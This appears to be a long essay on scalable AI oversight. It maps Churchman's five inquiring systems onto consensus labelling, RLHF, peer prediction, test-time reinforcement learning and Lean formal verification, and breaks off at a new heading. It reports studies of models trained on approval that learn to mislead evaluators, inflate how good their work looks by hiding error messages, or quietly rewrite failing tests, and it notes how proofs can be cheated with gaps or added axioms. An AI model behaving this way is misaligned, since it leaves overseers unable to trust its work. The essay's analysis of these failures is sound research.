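# Which Model of Inquiry Should Scalable AI Oversight Embody?

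## Scalable oversight and five accounts of what justifies a conclusion

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how a weaker supervisor can judge or train a stronger AI system on work the supervisor cannot fully check. The supervisor may be a person, a team or a less capable model, and "weaker" means weaker at the task. For example, a physician may know far more than a language model about one patient but still be the weaker party when the model produces a statistical analysis of ten thousand patients.

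The need arises from how developers build and release these systems. In one common form of training, a judge picks the best of two or more answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the system to produce more answers like it. Later, before a release or before a customer uses the work, somebody judges the output again to approve or refuse it. Both practices rely on the judge's verdict tracking the quality of the answer. When the judge cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one that looks right, errors get approved and, worse, training rewards the system for whatever convinced the judge.

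A ratio expresses how much a verdict is worth. Take the probability that the judge accepts a sound answer and divide it by the probability that the judge accepts a flawed one. Bayes' theorem then gives:

odds that an accepted answer is sound = odds before the verdict × P(accept | sound) / P(accept | flawed)

If a judge accepts nine in ten sound answers and one in ten flawed ones, the ratio of the two rates is nine, and acceptance raises even odds that an answer is sound to nine to one. A judge who accepts both kinds equally often has a ratio of one, so acceptance doesn't change the odds, however confident the judge feels. Scalable oversight is in effect the attempt to keep this ratio well above one as the work exceeds the judge's abilities.

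### A program nobody can read in full

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to rewrite its records program. The system returns 30,000 lines of code and claims that no user can read a record outside their clearance. The hospital's reviewers can read about 3,000 of those lines before management must decide whether to use the program.

The claim is hard to check because it covers every user, every record and every route through the program. A single route that lets one clerk open one psychiatric file makes it false. Daily use would not reveal such a flaw, because the program would keep working normally for everyone, including the clerk.

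Reviewers may lack time, skill, or access to the facts, and these are separate problems. Lack of time is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the program contains one flawed line and the reviewers read a random tenth of the code. They have a one in ten chance of reading the flawed line, so even if they never overlook anything, they will accept the flawed program nine times in ten. This puts the ratio at 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A manager who thought such a flaw 20 per cent likely should still think it about 18 per cent likely after a clean review. If the flaw arises only from two lines in distant files, each harmless alone, the reviewers need both in their sample, and the chance drops to about one in a hundred. If ten flaws are scattered independently through the code, they have a 65 per cent chance of reading at least one. Real reviewers start with the code that controls access instead of reading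 at random, which makes them much more likely to find a flaw there and less likely to find one elsewhere.

The chance of catching a flaw also depends on the reviewers' skill. Let *r* be the share of the code that the reviewers read and *s* the chance that they recognise a flawed line when they read it. They catch a single flaw with probability *r* × *s*. Unlimited time would raise *r* to one but would not change *s*. For instance, the program might check a user's clearance when it first opens a record but skip the check when it fetches a stored copy to save time. A reviewer who has never dealt with stored copies of this kind could read the flawed line ten times and see nothing wrong.

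Even reviewers with unlimited time and perfect skill could not confirm the claim by reading the 30,000 lines, because part of what makes it true or false is not in the code. The program grants access according to a table in the hospital's live database that lists the clearance attached to each job. If that table gives ward clerks the same clearance as consultants, patients' information is exposed even if the code is perfect. Reviewers might also want to know what the AI system did while it worked, such as whether it ran the tests it reports or rewrote the ones that failed without saying so.

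Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. A second AI model that reads every line and flags suspicious ones would save the reviewers time, but it would help much less if they cannot tell whether a suspicion is justified. A model given only the code will not find the error in the clearance table.

### Churchman's question

Long before AI systems, people had to act on conclusions they could not fully inspect, and philosophers have disagreed about what justifies doing so. C. West Churchman, an American philosopher and pioneer of operations research, turned their disagreement into a design problem. In *On Inquiring Systems* (1962), an essay for the System Development Corporation, he asked how one would design "a system especially suited to create knowledge" if one could start from scratch. On this view, science is one of several possible systems for creating knowledge. Its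 form is largely a historical accident, and it may be poorly designed. Churchman likewise treated the way people actually learn as "only one alternative design, and not necessarily the best."

His book *The Design of Inquiring Systems* followed in 1971. It is out of print and hard to read, so *Churchman's Inquiring Systems* (Linden, Kuhn and colleagues, 2007) summarises its main chapters for information systems researchers. Churchman defines inquiry in his book as "an activity which produces knowledge", and an inquiring system is any arrangement of people, rules or machines that does this. Kristo Ivanov, who compiled an index to the book at Umeå University, thought that the first wave of enthusiasm for artificial intelligence, in the 1960s, had apparently prompted it. One chapter uses DENDRAL, an early program that formed hypotheses in organic chemistry, as a worked example.

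In the passages that Linden and colleagues quote, Churchman calls knowledge "a potential for a certain type of action" and places it in the user of a collection of information, not in the collection itself. On that definition, a file of review reports gives the hospital no knowledge until somebody can use it to put a safe program into service or refuse an unsafe one. He also distinguishes the client, whose interests a system serves, from the decision maker, who controls its resources, and the designer, who plans it. In the hospital, the patients are the clients, or should be, the management is the decision maker, and whoever sets up the review is the designer. Scalable oversight addresses the designer's problem.

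Churchman's 1962 essay splits inquiry into twelve parts, among them choosing the problem, building a model, deducing its consequences, collecting data, analysing them, and deciding how to use the results. He then asks whether any part is "separable", meaning that its best design does not depend on the state of the others. Rationalists hold that deduction is separable, and empiricists hold that observation is. Churchman doubts that observation, at least, is separable, because nobody can measure how well an observer performs without knowing what the observation is for. An observer who stops once the facts satisfy an employer's curiosity does well for that purpose but badly for another, such as finding new problems. Similarly, a review by the hospital's reviewers may be good enough to approve a trial on invented patients but far too weak to approve the program for real ones, even though the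 reviewers read the same lines with the same care.

Later writers reduced an inquiring system to four parts: inputs, an operator, outputs and a guarantor. Ing reproduces the diagram of these parts, from a 1993 book by Ian Mitroff and Harold Linstone, in *Inquiring systems and asking the right question*. In the hospital's case, the inputs are the code, the claim and whatever test results come with them. The operator is the procedure that turns these into a verdict, which is the output. The guarantor is the feature of the whole arrangement that should make the verdict trustworthy. Courtney, Croasdell and Paradice (1998) applied the scheme to learning in companies in *Inquiring Organizations*, and they regard its elaborate provision for guaranteeing results as one of its most distinctive features. In terms of the ratio above, a guarantor is the reason to believe that few flawed answers get past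 the operator.

Any guarantor can itself be questioned. Churchman's example, as Linden and colleagues report it, is an experimenter who times events with a clock and assumes that the clock runs properly. The experimenter could test it against a second clock, but then the second clock would be open to the same doubt. Churchman's guarantors do not end this regress. Each is a point where some school of philosophers was prepared to stop, and a designer who borrows the guarantor accepts the risk of stopping there.

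The AI system's own assurance seems too weak to justify a conclusion. Churchman takes the category of knowledge by hearsay from Spinoza and applies it to whatever a programmer has stored in a computer's memory, since "nothing in the computer" guarantees its accuracy. The system's claim about clearances is likewise hearsay until something else supports it. The supporting evidence may be unreliable too. In the 1962 essay Churchman recalls Descartes' deceiving God, who controls the flow of evidence and can arrange the world so that "the more convinced a man was, the more wrong he was". AI oversight faces a milder version of this problem. If the system that wrote the records program also wrote the program's tests, comments and opening summary, then the reviewers' evidence comes largely from the system they are reviewing. Even without any intention to deceive, a system whose training rewarded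 it for convincing judges will tend to supply convincing evidence, and it may do so whether or not the program is sound.

### The five inquirers

Churchman's book describes five designs, and much of its argument depends on their order, because each design addresses something the previous one left out. Reviewers can apply all five to the hospital's claim, and each gives them a different question to ask about it.

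The Leibnizian inquirer derives conclusions from axioms by formal rules, without outside input. One component combines symbols into sentences, another tests each sentence by logic, and those that pass join a growing network of connected truths, which Churchman calls a "fact net". In this design, a statement counts as true because it follows from the axioms, and the guarantor is valid proof together with the consistency of the whole network. A Leibnizian reviewer would ask which premises the hospital's claim can be derived from by reasoning alone, and whether every step is valid. Test runs and expert opinion would not count. In Churchman's account, the design has no way to distinguish a net that describes reality from one that is only internally consistent.

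The Lockean inquirer begins from the opposite end, with observations, and holds that truth lies in experience. It receives simple inputs, labels them ("green", "soft", "secure") and generalises by induction from the labelled cases. Since a single observer can mislabel, Churchman surrounds the inquirer with a community that uses the same basic labels. If members disagree about an input, they look at it again until they reach consensus, and that consensus is the guarantor. A Lockean reviewer of the records program would want to know what the data show, how many competent people have looked, how far they agree, and how probable it is that they are right. Courtney and colleagues suspect that an organisation under pressure, with no time to validate knowledge as scientists do, will often find such a consensus the only reasonable guarantor available. This probably describes many hospitals.

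The Kantian inquirer drops the Lockean community's assumption that there is one basic way to describe what everybody is looking at. Nobody can collect data without some prior idea of what to look for, so theory and observation depend on each other. Truth lies in how well the two match, and this fit is the guarantor. The design therefore keeps a stock of different models, puts the same problem through several of them, and has an executive routine that switches off those that perform badly. Linden and colleagues give the example of the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters run several models of a storm's path and put most trust in those that did well in past seasons or that agree on the current storm. For the hospital, the question would be which combination of model and evidence best supports the claim, and whether the program still looks safe to someone who models it as, for instance,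 a flow of information between departments instead of a list of permissions.

In the Hegelian inquirer, truth comes out of conflict between opposing models. One party holds a thesis and reads the data to support it as strongly as possible. A second party, trying to destroy that thesis, reads the same data against it. An onlooker, whom Churchman calls the over-observer, watches the conflict and tries to form a wider view that absorbs both. The characteristic question is whether somebody could seriously defend the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, and what they would have to assume to do so. Accounts differ on where the guarantor lies. Courtney and colleagues place it in the objectivity of the over-observer, a "bigger" mind than either contestant. Others place it in the conflict itself, which exposes assumptions that agreement would have hidden. The difference matters for oversight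 because the hospital has no judge with a bigger mind than the AI system. The Hegelian design can help there only if the conflict itself makes the decision manageable for a judge of modest ability.

The last design comes from Edgar A. Singer Jr., who studied under William James at Harvard and later taught Churchman. *Singerian Inquiring Systems* (Churchman, 1970), a draft of the chapter on Singer, starts from metrology, the science of measurement. A measuring system needs units, a standard to which people can appeal when their readings differ, and a purpose that determines how fine the readings should be. Singerian inquiry extends this to knowledge in general. Truth is pragmatic, relative to the goals of the inquiry, and every result is provisional. In Richard Mason's description, which introduces the summary by Linden and colleagues, such a system presents each result as one its users ought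 to accept as true until further inquiry alters it. When readings agree, the system measures more finely. Courtney and colleagues name replicability, overseen by an over-observer, as the guarantor, which should also include the continual revision of the standards themselves in light of the purposes they serve. A Singerian reviewer would start by asking whether the question is the right one, whether it is broad enough, and how much of it merely reflects the habits of the people who asked it. The claim about clearances doesn't address whether the clearances are sensible, or whether an emergency doctor can open a record quickly enough to save a life.

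### Laws, facts and the odd one out

Mason arranges four of the five schools in a two-by-two table. One axis is whether the laws an inquirer assumes at the outset predominate over the facts the inquirer collects later, and the other is whether the facts predominate over the laws. The short descriptions in the cells are Mitroff's.

| | **Assumed laws predominate** | **Assumed laws do not predominate** |
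|---|---|---|
| **Collected facts predominate** | Kantian inquiry (criticism): synthetic, multi-model systems | Lockean inquiry (empiricism): experiential, inductive, consensual systems |
| **Collected facts do not predominate** | Leibnizian inquiry (rationalism): formal-deductive systems | Hegelian inquiry (dialectic): conflictual, synthetic systems |

The Leibnizian and Lockean cells are straightforward, but the other two need a charitable reading. Taken literally, the Kantian cell must be empty, because laws cannot predominate over facts while facts predominate over laws. Mason says that Kantian inquiry puts laws and facts "on equal footing" and moves back and forth between them until they fit. But we would also expect equal footing where neither predominates, which is the Hegelian cell. In Mason's commentary, the difference is that Hegelian inquiry makes both laws and facts secondary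 to the argument between the opposed parties, whereas Kantian inquiry relies on them directly. It seems best to read "predominate" as "carry the burden of justification". The four cells are then consistent, and a designer of oversight can use the table to ask whether a given method relies on prior rules, observed cases, both together, or an argument between opposed parties.

Singer has no cell in the table. According to Mason, Churchman found each of the other four schools inadequate, chiefly because none can handle the complexity of whole systems, and built the fifth to draw on their strengths where appropriate. A Singerian inquirer therefore has no fixed answer to Mason's two questions. It may rely on proof for one part of the records program and on observation for another, and later revise both choices. It also asks what the inquiry is for, which the table leaves out.

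The five designs are named after philosophers but should not be read as scholarship on them. Churchman, as quoted by Courtney and colleagues, recast older theories of knowledge "in the language and design of inquiring systems", and he named each school after one of its philosophers. He also changed the designs over time. In the 1962 essay, he credits Locke with avoiding the need to define a class of competent observers by resting objectivity on the simplicity of sensations, but in his book nine years later, the community of observers is central to the Lockean design. Kant has a single built-in framework of space and time in the essay, and the stock of alternative models comes from the later book. A historian might well object to all this, but the objection does not affect the designs, which should be judged by whether they would work. The fifth name, Singer, does not refer to Peter Singer,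 though readers who know the ethics of AI may think of him first.

Churchman did not apply his scheme to AI oversight, and a web search turned up no work that does, though some may well exist. Pairing consensus labelling with Locke, formal verification with Leibniz, ensembles of models with Kant, debate with Hegel and repeated testing with Singer is therefore an interpretation. It does not depend on what the inventors of these methods had read, and the fit will be looser in some cases than in others, because methods in practice mix their guarantors. If the hospital has five reviewers vote on the records program and then hires an outsider to attack the majority's reasons, it relies on agreement at one stage and on conflict at the next, and either can fail while the other holds.

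## Consensus labelling, where agreement among judges is the guarantee

In consensus labelling, several judges label the same item without consulting one another, and the label that most of them choose becomes the official one. For example, five reviewers might each mark the hospital's records program "safe" or "unsafe", and the management would adopt the majority's label. Developers of language models use a similar procedure to produce training data, where the item is usually a pair of answers to one request and the label records which answer the judge preferred.

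### From votes to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a system to follow such preferences. The developer either keeps every vote or reduces the votes on each pair to a majority label. Training requires far more comparisons than people could make, so the developer fits a separate reward model that scores each answer and predicts the votes from the scores. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

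The Bradley-Terry formula normally links the scores to the votes. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, a judge is equally likely to prefer either. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of two gives it 88 per cent. Conversely, if three in four judges prefer A, the reward model should score A higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap in scores therefore measures how far judges agree, and no term in the formula depends on whether A is correct. Suppose 60 per cent of judges prefer a fluent wrong answer to an awkward right one. The wrong answer then leads by 0.41, and because training pushes the model towards whatever scores higher, the model can end up giving the wrong answer nearly every time. Developers usually add a penalty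 for straying far from the original model, which limits this push but does not reverse it.

This is close to Churchman's Lockean community, except that his design sends a disputed input back to the members until they agree. Linden and colleagues compare this process to a Google application in which two people labelled the same picture until they reached the same word. They also note that some Lockean systems attach a measure of confidence to their generalisations. Majority labelling does neither. Votes of five to nothing and three to two both produce the label "safe", and the two dissenters' reasons are lost.

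One way to restore the missing step is the Delphi method, a procedure for questioning a panel of experts in rounds. As Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, describe it, a small team summarises the panel's answers and sends them back, and the members, who are to some degree anonymous, may revise their views. But once members have seen what the group thinks, their later answers are no longer independent evidence, and a panel can converge on a mistake as easily as on the truth. (Whether structured conflict serves groups better than consensus is a matter for experiment.)

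### What agreement between two reviewers is worth

Two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree nearly always, whether or not they read the code. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. Suppose reviewers A and B each judge the same 100 programs:

| | **B: safe** | **B: unsafe** |
|---|---|---|
| **A: safe** | 80 | 10 |
| **A: unsafe** | 5 | 5 |

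They agree on 85 programs. A calls 90 per cent of the programs safe and B calls 85 per cent safe, so if each had handed out those verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78 per cent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

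The low figure comes from the cases that matter most to the hospital. Of the 20 programs that at least one reviewer objected to, the reviewers agreed on only five.

A high kappa would still not show that the reviewers are right. If both learned from the same manual that checking a user's clearance once is enough, they will pass every program that skips the check on stored copies, and their kappa could be 1. Reviewers' carelessness or confusion can show up in kappa, but a mistake they all make cannot.

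### Condorcet's theorem and the wrong side of one half

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It assumes that a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, that each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and that the votes are independent. For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) over every *k* greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. Adding voters therefore makes the majority much more reliable if the judges are modestly competent, but much less reliable if they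 are slightly incompetent.

A judge who guesses at random will be right half the time, so judges do worse than that only if something draws them to the wrong answer. This often happens on hard tasks. Once an AI system has removed the errors people notice, only errors they miss remain, and a reviewer who finds no error will normally write "safe".

A judge can also have high overall accuracy and still be right less than half the time on the cases that matter most. Suppose each of the hospital's reviewers objects to 5 per cent of sound programs and 30 per cent of flawed ones, and that one program in five is flawed. Each reviewer is then right 82 per cent of the time overall. But on flawed programs *p* is 0.3, so a majority of five independent reviewers catches only 16 per cent of them, and a majority of 101 would catch almost none.

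The ratio that measures a verdict's worth is 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4, for one reviewer's approval, and about 1.2 for approval by a majority of five, so paying four more reviewers would make the hospital's verdict worth less. If the management instead lets a single objection block approval, it will approve 77 per cent of sound programs and 17 per cent of flawed ones, which raises the ratio to about 4.6. This rule is also closer to Churchman's design, because disputed programs are reviewed again. The drawback is that nearly a quarter of sound programs are sent back too. The rule also relies on the reviewers missing different things, so the gain shrinks if their errors are correlated. If none of the five has ever dealt with stored copies, five approvals are worth about as much as one.

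### Evaluators who got worse

Training that rewards a model for winning approval might by itself push judges' accuracy below one half. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and one to general preferences from a public chatbot site. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, a stand-in for the checks that people ran in a pilot study. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers knew the correct verdicts.

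| **Task and reward** | **Human approval** | **Evaluators' error rate** | **Share of wrong outputs approved** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained model's outputs were hardly more correct than the untrained model's. Evaluators did not become lazier, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators thought of but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's full tests, against 58.3 per cent for the untrained model's program. When answering questions, the trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics.

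In the first row of the table, evaluators' accuracy fell from 57 per cent to 41.5 per cent, crossing Condorcet's 50 per cent threshold. If every question were equally hard and the evaluators independent, the majority of a 101-member panel would have gone from being right 93 per cent of the time to about 4 per cent. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the actual fall would be smaller, but a larger panel would not have prevented it.

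In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and argued that faults in the set-up probably account for much of the effect. On the question task, the reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. The model in training was given only the beginning of each story, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases was too little to determine the answer, so it could only learn to sound right. Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward and a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it did not fall as the reward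 increased.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they reran only one of its three settings. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators also have limited information, but the original paper presents its training as standard practice and mentions neither restriction. The human study still shows that evaluators approved more wrong outputs after this training, but it is poor evidence that RLHF has the same effect when the reward model has access to what it is judging. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in commercial systems optimised for users' feedback.

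### Judges who see only part of what happened

A reward model without the story is an extreme case of a problem that *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically. Earlier theory assumed that judges see everything the system does. If such judges choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited comparisons reveal how much they value every course of action, up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best. In the paper's model, the judge sees only observations and forms a belief about what produced them. Training then maximises how good the work appears under that belief.

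Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and that a user who sees a log without errors thinks there is an 80% chance the installation succeeded. A failure with a visible error then scores 0, but the same failure with the error hidden scores 0.8. Lang and colleagues call the difference between apparent and true value the overestimation error, and a system that increases it engages in "deceptive inflation". The opposite fault, "overjustification", is giving up true value to make a good impression, for example by cluttering the output with logs showing that all went well. They prove that when the same events always produce the same observations, a system that maximises apparent value either does the best possible job or commits at least one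 of these faults. A panel of 101 users would be no safer than one, since they would all see the same clean log.

The hospital's reviewers never see the clearance table in the live database, so their approval means "safe, assuming the table is right". *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a way to use such assumptions. If the developer knew what the judges believed the AI had done, it could treat their approval as applying to that behaviour rather than to the actual behaviour. The paper recalls an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew of the mistake could have concluded that people want the ball grasped, and trained for that.

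The proposal covers judges who lack skill as well as those who lack access. A judge may see every line of a mathematical proof and still hold a false belief about whether it is correct. But it is hard to find out what judges believe, and even exact knowledge of their beliefs sometimes leaves several sets of values that fit the feedback equally well. Lang and Forré suggest building the model of beliefs from a large AI model's internal representations, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this. If the hospital already knew that its reviewers were assuming the table was correct, it would probably have somebody check the table instead of modelling the reviewers' beliefs.

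### A scheme that survived two years of experts

Evaluators who spend only a few minutes each may be an unfair test of consensus. Cryptographers take years, publish their designs and invite rivals to break them. HAWK, a digital signature scheme for proving who sent a message, was meant to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years and was in the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not a specialist in the field. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For a small version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker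 News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on July 29, 2026, the day after publication.

The designers' own account suggests that the experts' agreement was worth something. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, recalls three or four earlier attacks that "came very close", and another cryptographer who had worked on one of them thought that only a modest step had been missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. The experts were looking in the right place, and it seems likely that they would have found the flaw with more time. They agreed that nobody had broken HAWK yet, but how much this proves depends on how strong the attackers have been so far. Such a consensus therefore needs re-examining when a new kind of attacker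 arrives.

The designers could accept the verdict quickly because anyone can run the attack code and see whether it recovers a key. Anthropic's second result, a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, cannot be run in practice. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers, who had to learn much of the field as they went, took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. When running the work can't show whether it is correct, agreement again depends on what the judges can follow, and this is the case for most of the records program. Opening a psychiatric file from a clerk's account would immediately show that the program is faulty, but no comparable demonstration would show that it is correct.

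### Agreement without people

Some developers have removed the human judges. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. No one supplies the correct answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result in which TTRL raised the accuracy of one model's majority answer from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

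This is puzzling, because votes among a model's own samples seem to add no information that the model didn't already have. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that on a single question, this reward pushes the model towards its most likely answer, right or wrong, until it gives no other.

Wilson and colleagues explain the gain by looking at many questions at once. Training adds up the adjustments from a whole batch of questions, and any one question contributes less than 1 per cent of the change in its own answers. Wrong labels do little damage if they push in unrelated directions, because the pushes cancel. If they share a direction, then however large the batch, a sideways error remains, whose size relative to the correct adjustment approaches

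ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

Here ε is the share of wrong labels, s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct adjustments, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how consistently each kind points in the same direction across questions. When ρ_e is zero, the error vanishes at any ε. The measurements are consistent with this. Randomly reversing 30 per cent of correct rewards left the direction of training intact, while reversing the same share by a common rule based on answer length destroyed it. In one batch, the combined adjustment still favoured the right answer on 82 per cent of the 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong.

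So the method can work when a model's mistakes are scattered, and Wilson and colleagues expect it to fail on widely held misconceptions and on questions that training revisits until their errors accumulate. Even in their own runs, training on true answers finished ahead. Other work from 2026 documents the failures:

- *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracks a model training on competition problems and shows that its agreement with itself rose much faster under voting than under true labels, because consistent wrong answers earned full reward.
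- *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns training that returns to a fixed set of questions. The reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority, and the paper describes a period in training when that majority collapses.
- Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that rewards without true answers helped models with strong earlier training in the subject, while models without it quickly reached high rewards but improved little on new problems.

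A model that answered "0" to every question would agree with itself perfectly, so high agreement doesn't show whether answers are right or wrong. More samples don't solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error of a majority label into chance error from a small sample and bias that would remain with unlimited samples. Its method reduces the harm from chance error and did at least as well as the best rival in 24 of 30 comparisons. The paper notes that the bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. In Condorcet's terms, the size of a model's majority doesn't show whether its chance of answering correctly is above or below one half.

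A related approach looks for agreement across questions instead of within one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for labels that do not contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other. If it labels 50 arguments valid or invalid, for example, each label should be predictable from the other 49. The method matched or exceeded human supervision in the paper's tests, and an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, trained without human labels, performed about as well as its human-supervised counterpart. The guarantor is partly Leibnizian, because the method depends on consistency within a network of statements, but it also includes what the model learned from human text before the search began. For this reason, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the full process as semi-supervised,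 and its theoretical case for coherence relies on the pretrained model being the best available approximation to the source of the data.

This is a reasonable bet on topics that people have written about at length and mostly correctly, but a worse one for the hospital's program. Programs can be sorted consistently by whether they respect every clearance, but also by whether they look like well-made hospital software, and the model may find the second property easier to predict. If the model that wrote the program also supplies the votes or labels, it will probably repeat whatever misunderstanding produced the flaw.

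### Paying judges for informative reports

Economists have a more refined answer to the problem of empty agreement, called peer prediction. It pays judges based on how their reports compare with those of other judges, so it doesn't require the correct answer. In one simple version, a reviewer earns a point for matching a colleague's verdict on the same program and loses a point for matching that colleague's verdict on a different, randomly chosen program. Two reviewers who always write "safe" match on both, so they earn nothing. Reviewers A and B from the table above would earn about 0.85 − 0.78 = 0.07 points per program, which is the numerator of kappa.

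The scoring rule also encourages honesty, at least between A and B. When A finds a problem, B reports "unsafe" half the time, against 15 per cent overall. A can therefore expect 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 points for reporting the problem and 0.50 − 0.85 = −0.35 points for writing "safe". This discourages reviewers from skipping the code or going along with the usual verdict, and a developer could use the same rule to reward AI judges.

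The rule does not deal with reviewers who can't see the flaw. Suppose A is a specialist who notices that the program skips the clearance check on stored copies, and knows that B has never heard of the problem. The program is tidy and well documented, so A expects B to call it safe with probability 0.90. Reporting the flaw now brings A 0.10 − 0.15, a loss of 0.05 points, while hiding it gains A 0.05. Because the rule rewards A for reporting what B is likely to see, A loses points by reporting a flaw that only A has the knowledge to notice.

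Peer prediction can also pay both reviewers for judging the wrong thing. If half the programs are tidy and the reviewers agree on tidiness 95 per cent of the time, they would earn 0.45 points per program by writing "safe" for the tidy ones and "unsafe" for the rest, more than six times what they earn for trying to judge security. Peer prediction requires the reviewers' observations to be correlated mainly through the truth, but on work beyond their competence, they may be correlated more strongly through the work's appearance. To pay the specialist properly, the hospital would need a second specialist among the peers or a bonus that does not depend on peers, such as one for showing that a clerk's account can open the file.

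## Formal verification, where a checked proof is the guarantee

Peer prediction underpays the specialist because the payment depends on what colleagues can see. Formal verification doesn't rely on colleagues. Someone writes the claim in a formal language, whoever wants it accepted supplies a proof in the same language, and a computer program checks every step. If the hospital had a valid proof that the records program never skips the clearance check, it could accept that claim even if none of its reviewers had ever heard of stored copies.

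### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs. Most of the results below use Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created. In Lean, a statement is a "type", which fixes what counts as a proof of it, and a proof is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the right type, which a computer can do mechanically.

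Suppose somebody has already defined what it means to be a clerk and to have basic clearance. A small theorem might then look like this:

```
theorem ana_cleared
  (rule : ∀ u, Clerk u → Basic u)
  (fact : Clerk ana) :
  Basic ana := rule ana fact
```

The two lines in brackets state the premises that every clerk has basic clearance and that Ana is a clerk. The last line gives the conclusion and then, after `:=`, the proof. The premise `rule` works like a function that turns a proof that someone is a clerk into a proof that they have basic clearance, so the proof applies it to Ana and to `fact`. If `fact` were a proof that Ben is a clerk, the types would not match and Lean would reject the proof.

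Serious proofs chain together millions of such steps. Their authors write in shorthand, which a large part of Lean called the elaborator expands into a complete proof object. A smaller program, the kernel, then checks that object. The elaborator is "untrusted by design" (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*) because the kernel should reject a bad proof wherever it came from. The kernel applies the same check to a proof of any length, whether it comes from a professor, a swarm of AI agents or a model that would deceive its users.

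Authors can still cheat without using an invalid step. Lean lets them leave a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, or add axioms, which could include the conclusion itself. A supervisor has to rule out both, which is easy to automate.

In the terms used earlier for the hospital's reviewers, the kernel reads every line of the proof (*r* = 1) and almost never misses an invalid step (*s* ≈ 1). The supervisor needs computing power instead of skill, sometimes a lot of it. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls trying to check a 13-million-line proof from Anthropic. His own machine quickly ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until Anthropic had lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

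A missing proof is weak evidence that a program is unsafe, because the prover may have failed to find a proof for a safe program.

### A Leibnizian inquirer with three axioms

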